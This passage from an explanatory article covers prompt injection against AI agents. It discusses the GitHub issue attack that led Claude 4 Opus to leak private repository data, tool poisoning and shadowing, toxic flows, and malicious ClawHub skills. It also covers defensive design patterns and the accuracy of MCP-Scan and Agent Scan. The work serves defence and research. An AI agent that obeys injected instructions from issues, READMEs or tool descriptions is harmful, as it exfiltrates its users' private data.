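Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that model alignment is not enough. Claude 4 Opus was a new model with extensive safety training, but a fairly simple issue still misled it. They add that general training cannot anticipate what each organisation considers private or permitted. For example, a model cannot tell from a README's text whether the owner would mind its being public.

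Beurer-Kellner's deeper doubt goes back to his April example of an agent that has to follow a library's README to install the library. In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, the commenter wat10000 gave a concrete example of the counterargument. An agent should find the Bitcoin wallets on a hard drive and upload them if its user tells it to, but it must refuse if the instruction comes from the README of a library the user asked it to install. The commenter added that the whole idea of agents is flawed if nobody can build a model that makes this distinction.

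The Bitcoin example is easy to judge because uploading wallets has nothing to do with installing a library. The GitHub issue is harder because developers do use issues to request README changes, and an agent that handles issues is supposed to act on such requests. The agent's mistake was to use information from private repositories to fulfil the request.

In the discussion of the GitHub case, Fischer said that OpenAI had proposed training models to trust tool outputs less than user instructions, and that this does not work against these attacks either. The demonstration does not support that claim, because it used an Anthropic model. Some newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 in Shaikh and Montaruli's results, resist known attacks almost completely. But a rule that blocks a harmful tool call does not depend on how the attacker words the injection.

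### What application developers can do

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and a group of other researchers set out rules of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They start from the assumption that some injections will fool the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, its developer must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent like this:

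| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls each read one untrusted item and return a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools |
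| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the untrusted data |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt from the context before the model writes its answer |

Plan-then-execute would have stopped the GitHub attack. If the user had asked the agent to look at the open issues, it would have planned to list them, read them and report back. The agent would have read the malicious issue only after settling on this plan, so the issue could not have added a call to a private repository or a pull request. It could still have distorted the report. If the user had asked the agent to resolve the issues, the plan would have included a pull request, and the attacker could have influenced what the agent wrote in it.

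The pattern is less effective against tool poisoning. The model has to read the tool descriptions to make a plan, so a poisoned description can shape the plan from the start. Developers who use the pattern still need Beurer-Kellner's earlier measures for tool descriptions.

The researchers also consider a solution to the README problem for coding agents. A model without tools would convert outside documentation into a strict technical format that limits even the length of function names, and an injection would be unlikely to survive the conversion. But the agent would lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful, and it could hardly follow installation steps written in ordinary prose.

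Every pattern gives up some flexibility in this way. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on the language models of the time are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they advise developers to build agents for specific tasks. On Hacker News two weeks earlier, Beurer-Kellner had defended broad access, saying that people want general agents. But his paper suggests that developers who need firm guarantees will have to build narrower ones.

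## What does MCP-Scan do, and how much of the problem can it cover?

People who have already connected an agent to several MCP servers usually cannot redesign the agent, but they can check what the servers send to the model. On 11 April 2025, ten days after their first report on tool poisoning, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer announced MCP-Scan, a free, open-source program that does this check, in Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

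### What happens in a scan

The user starts MCP-Scan with a single command. It then works through these steps:

1. It finds the configuration files of clients such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, and reads which servers the user has set up.
2. It connects to each server and collects the tool descriptions, as a client would.
3. It checks the descriptions for hidden instructions, partly on the user's machine and partly by sending them to Invariant's online service.
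4. It looks for descriptions from one server that refer to another server, which can be a sign of tool shadowing.
5. It compares the hash of each description with the hash from the last scan, and reports any change.

A separate command, `inspect`, prints the descriptions without evaluating them. Users can then read the text that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer want clients to display, but only if they think to run the command.

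Step 2 carries a risk because the scanner has to start a local server to get its descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that any malicious code in the server's start-up routine runs before the scan is complete. The scanner's current version shows the exact command it will run and asks for permission first. Snyk's *Agent Scan* page, which documents that version, recommends scanning untrusted servers in a sandbox.

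### Changes between scans

On a first scan there is no earlier hash to compare with, so MCP-Scan can check a tool's description only by its content. Version 0.4, documented in *mcp-scan*, let users approve a tool's hash and contribute it to a shared whitelist. New users could compare a tool's hash with such a list, but they would have to trust whoever approved the entry.

The scan also runs only when the user asks for it, so it can miss a change like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the server altered its description on the second launch. Since a scan starts the server, a user who scanned it before opening Cursor might have used up the harmless first launch, and Cursor would then have received the poisoned description. Another scan would have revealed the change, but possibly after the messages had been stolen.

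Invariant later added a proxy mode, which monitors live traffic. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* documentation describes it as a security layer that runs continuously in the background. While it runs, it inserts a local gateway into the client's configuration, and messages between the client and its servers pass through that gateway. Users can set rules to log or block tool calls, such as those containing a password. The proxy applies these rules on the user's machine, without sending anything to an outside service.

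With a suitable rule, the proxy could have stopped the leak that began with a malicious WhatsApp message, an attack that no scan of tool descriptions would have found. It could not have stopped the theft by postmark-mcp, because that happened inside the server.

### Toxic flow analysis

Every tool in the GitHub attack was legitimate, so a scanner had no poisoned description to find. On 29 July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of toxic flow analysis, which examines what an agent's tools can do in combination. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool uses, each possibly legitimate, in which the agent follows an attacker's instructions to read private data and send it to the attacker.

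Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps. The software first builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls, labeling each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then looks for dangerous sequences in the graph and scores them.

Suppose an agent has these three tools (the example is invented):

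| Tool | Returns text from strangers | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_reviews` | Yes | No | No |
| `search_notes` | No | Yes | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

If the agent uses each tool once, it can call them in six orders. An instruction hidden in a review can leak the notes only in the two orders where `send_email` comes last, because by then the agent has read both the review and the notes, whichever it read first. The analysis would warn about this set-up before anyone had written a malicious review. The user could prevent this leak by removing any one of the tools.

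Invariant argues that a proper analysis has to consider every combination of tools, because nobody knows in advance which ones an agent will use. Three tools have eight combinations, counting the empty one. The 77 or so tools of five average Claude connectors would have about 1.5 × 10²³. Nobody could test all of these, but with reliable labels a program can start by looking for tools that supply the three abilities.

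The result is a warning about what could happen, and many users will have chosen the risky combination on purpose. The labels can also be wrong. If they are based on a server's own descriptions, a tool described as adding numbers may not be labeled as a way to send data out, even if it passes its arguments to an attacker. In November 2025, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* called the technique promising but still in its early stages.

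### From MCP-Scan to Agent Scan

Snyk had bought Invariant Labs a month before the preview. Besides MCP-Scan, Snyk Labs (2025) listed three products in the purchase: Guardrails, which enforces rules on what agents do; Gateway, which intercepts their traffic; and Explorer, which displays records of their behaviour. In early 2026, Snyk extended the scanner to agent skills, packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. By May it had renamed the scanner Agent Scan.

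The scanner now supports 13 agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. Users need a Snyk account and an access token to run it. Snyk lists commands for scanning and inspecting, but no longer lists the proxy or the whitelist. Its main instructions also omit the hash comparison, which Snyk still advertised in the first package under the new name. It is unclear whether Snyk removed the check or only stopped describing it.

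MCP-Scan also has a background mode, which scans machines at regular intervals and reports to a company's security team. This shortens the time between scans, but the scanning is still not continuous. Companies have to contact Snyk to set it up.

The code remains public under the Apache 2.0 licence, and its developers were still changing it in late August 2026, according to ecosyste.ms. Invariant invited contributions at the launch, but Snyk no longer accepts code from outsiders.

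### The study of 3,984 skills

Skills create much the same problem as tool descriptions, because an agent reads their text as guidance. They can also include scripts for the agent to run. On 2 February 2026, Beurer-Kellner found a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. ClawHub removed it the next day, but the attacker published a renamed version within hours, according to Snyk (2026).

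Three days later, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) published a wider study, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. They used the MCP-Scan engine, which combines fixed rules with language models that act as judges, to scan a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. They treated prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads as critical findings.

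The scanner flagged 534 of the 3,984 skills ClawHub had ever hosted, or 13.4%, for at least one critical issue. The researchers reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. They did not have time to review every flag, so 76 is a minimum. That count includes, as separate skills, any copies that an attacker republished under a new name. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Eight were still available when the study came out.

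The 13.4% is therefore a rate of automated warnings, not of confirmed attacks. The company's own publicity blurred this difference. Snyk (2026) announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline of a blog post, but in the study 1,467 is the number of skills with at least one issue below the critical level, such as careless handling of passwords. The researchers say that such findings indicate exposure to risk rather than malicious intent.

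Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also report that their critical checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the top 100 skills from skills.sh. But they had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so the test could not include any malicious skill the scanner had missed entirely. They acknowledge that the result holds only for their test set and that a scan cannot guarantee security.

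### Independent tests

Outside researchers have measured much lower detection rates. For *When MCP Servers Attack*, researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. MCP-Scan caught four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It missed most of the others because the attacks were in code, tool results or other places that it was not designed to examine. More worryingly, it missed the other six servers with poisoned tool descriptions, the kind of attack it was built to detect.

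Tencent's competing scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, also caught only four of those ten. It did far better on malicious code because it has a language model read the server's files, but each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

The results for skills are similar. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills:

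| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms on benign skills |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |

Agent Scan's warnings were usually right, but a clean result was weak evidence that a skill was safe. The test may underrate the tool, though. Guo and colleagues classify Agent Scan as rule-based, while its developers say it also uses language models, so the test may not have used all of its checks. Most of the malicious skills also came from the researchers' own generator rather than real attackers.

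False alarms are harder to count outside a benchmark, because nobody knows which skills are malicious. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Snyk's scanner flagged 7.7% of the larger set of skills for which it had results. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend treating such flags as alerts that need context, not as verdicts.

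In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran MCP-Scan on 33 local MCP servers and got 37 findings. Of these, 33 were changes to tool definitions, which Cankurt judged mostly harmless. The test was small and had no known attacks, so it gives no detection rate. But it supports the concern that strict pinning produces many alerts about routine edits.

Fixed rules alone seem especially weak. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in an offline mode that only matches patterns. The scanner caught 15.9% of sessions with tampered servers and raised false alarms on 16.3% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. It often missed injections that used different wording. These results do not apply directly to MCP-Scan, but they show why its developers would want to use models as well, and why so much of the checking happens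 online.

### What the company receives

Online checking sends tool names and descriptions off the user's machine. At launch, Invariant Labs said it collected tool descriptions and their changes over time for security research. It told people who did not want to share them not to use the scanner. Version 0.4 also attached a persistent anonymous ID to each user's scans, unless the user opted out. Snyk now also receives the text of skills. Both companies say the scanner does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls.

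This matters little for someone who uses only public servers, because anyone can read those servers' tool descriptions. A company's internal tools are more sensitive, since their descriptions may reveal what systems the company runs and what data they hold. Invariant offered private deployments to interested customers.

### Did Invariant have an interest in raising the alarm?

Invariant sold protection against the problem it reported. Its launch post for MCP-Scan advertised early access to Guardrails, "our security platform that goes beyond just scanning". When Beurer-Kellner answered critics of the GitHub report on Hacker News, he linked to the Guardrails documentation. Snyk now offers the free scanner alongside a product for managing it across a company.

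The free release addresses part of this criticism, because nobody has to pay to check their servers and anyone can read the code that runs on their machine. But that code does not include the models that evaluate descriptions online. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes Snyk's scanner as closed-source and commercial, and leaves it out of a direct comparison partly for that reason. That description is wrong about the published program but fair about the online service, whose evaluations outsiders cannot fully inspect.

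An open scanner also cannot show that the threat is as common as Invariant, its maker, suggests. The misleading headline about 1,467 payloads is a good reason to read the company's numbers carefully. The evidence for the attacks themselves depends less on Invariant, because Trail of Bits and Willison reproduced the basic weakness without relying on its products.

### Does the scanner leave the work with users?

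Beurer-Kellner and Fischer want clients to show tool descriptions and detect changes to them. A client is well placed to do this because it receives every description before the model does and can withhold a tool until the user approves it. MCP-Scan relies on users to know it exists, run it often enough and decide what each warning means. If they do nothing, the client continues as before.

*When MCP Servers Attack* proposes dividing the work differently. Platforms that distribute servers would audit them before release and monitor them afterwards, while clients would check configurations and inspect messages as the agent works. Users would still need to be careful about what they install and limit what local servers can access.

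Scanning can fit this arrangement if a marketplace does it once for all its users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. Skills.sh already shows users the results of Snyk's scanner and two others. Other marketplaces would need an agreement with Snyk, because Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks accounts that do it.

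A marketplace check, like a scan run by the user, can still miss changes made afterward. In the February study, 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside code or instructions that someone could change after a review. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, included instructions for agents to check the site regularly and download new instructions when the version changed. The marketplace doesn't review those later instructions, so the client would have to check them when the agent downloads them.
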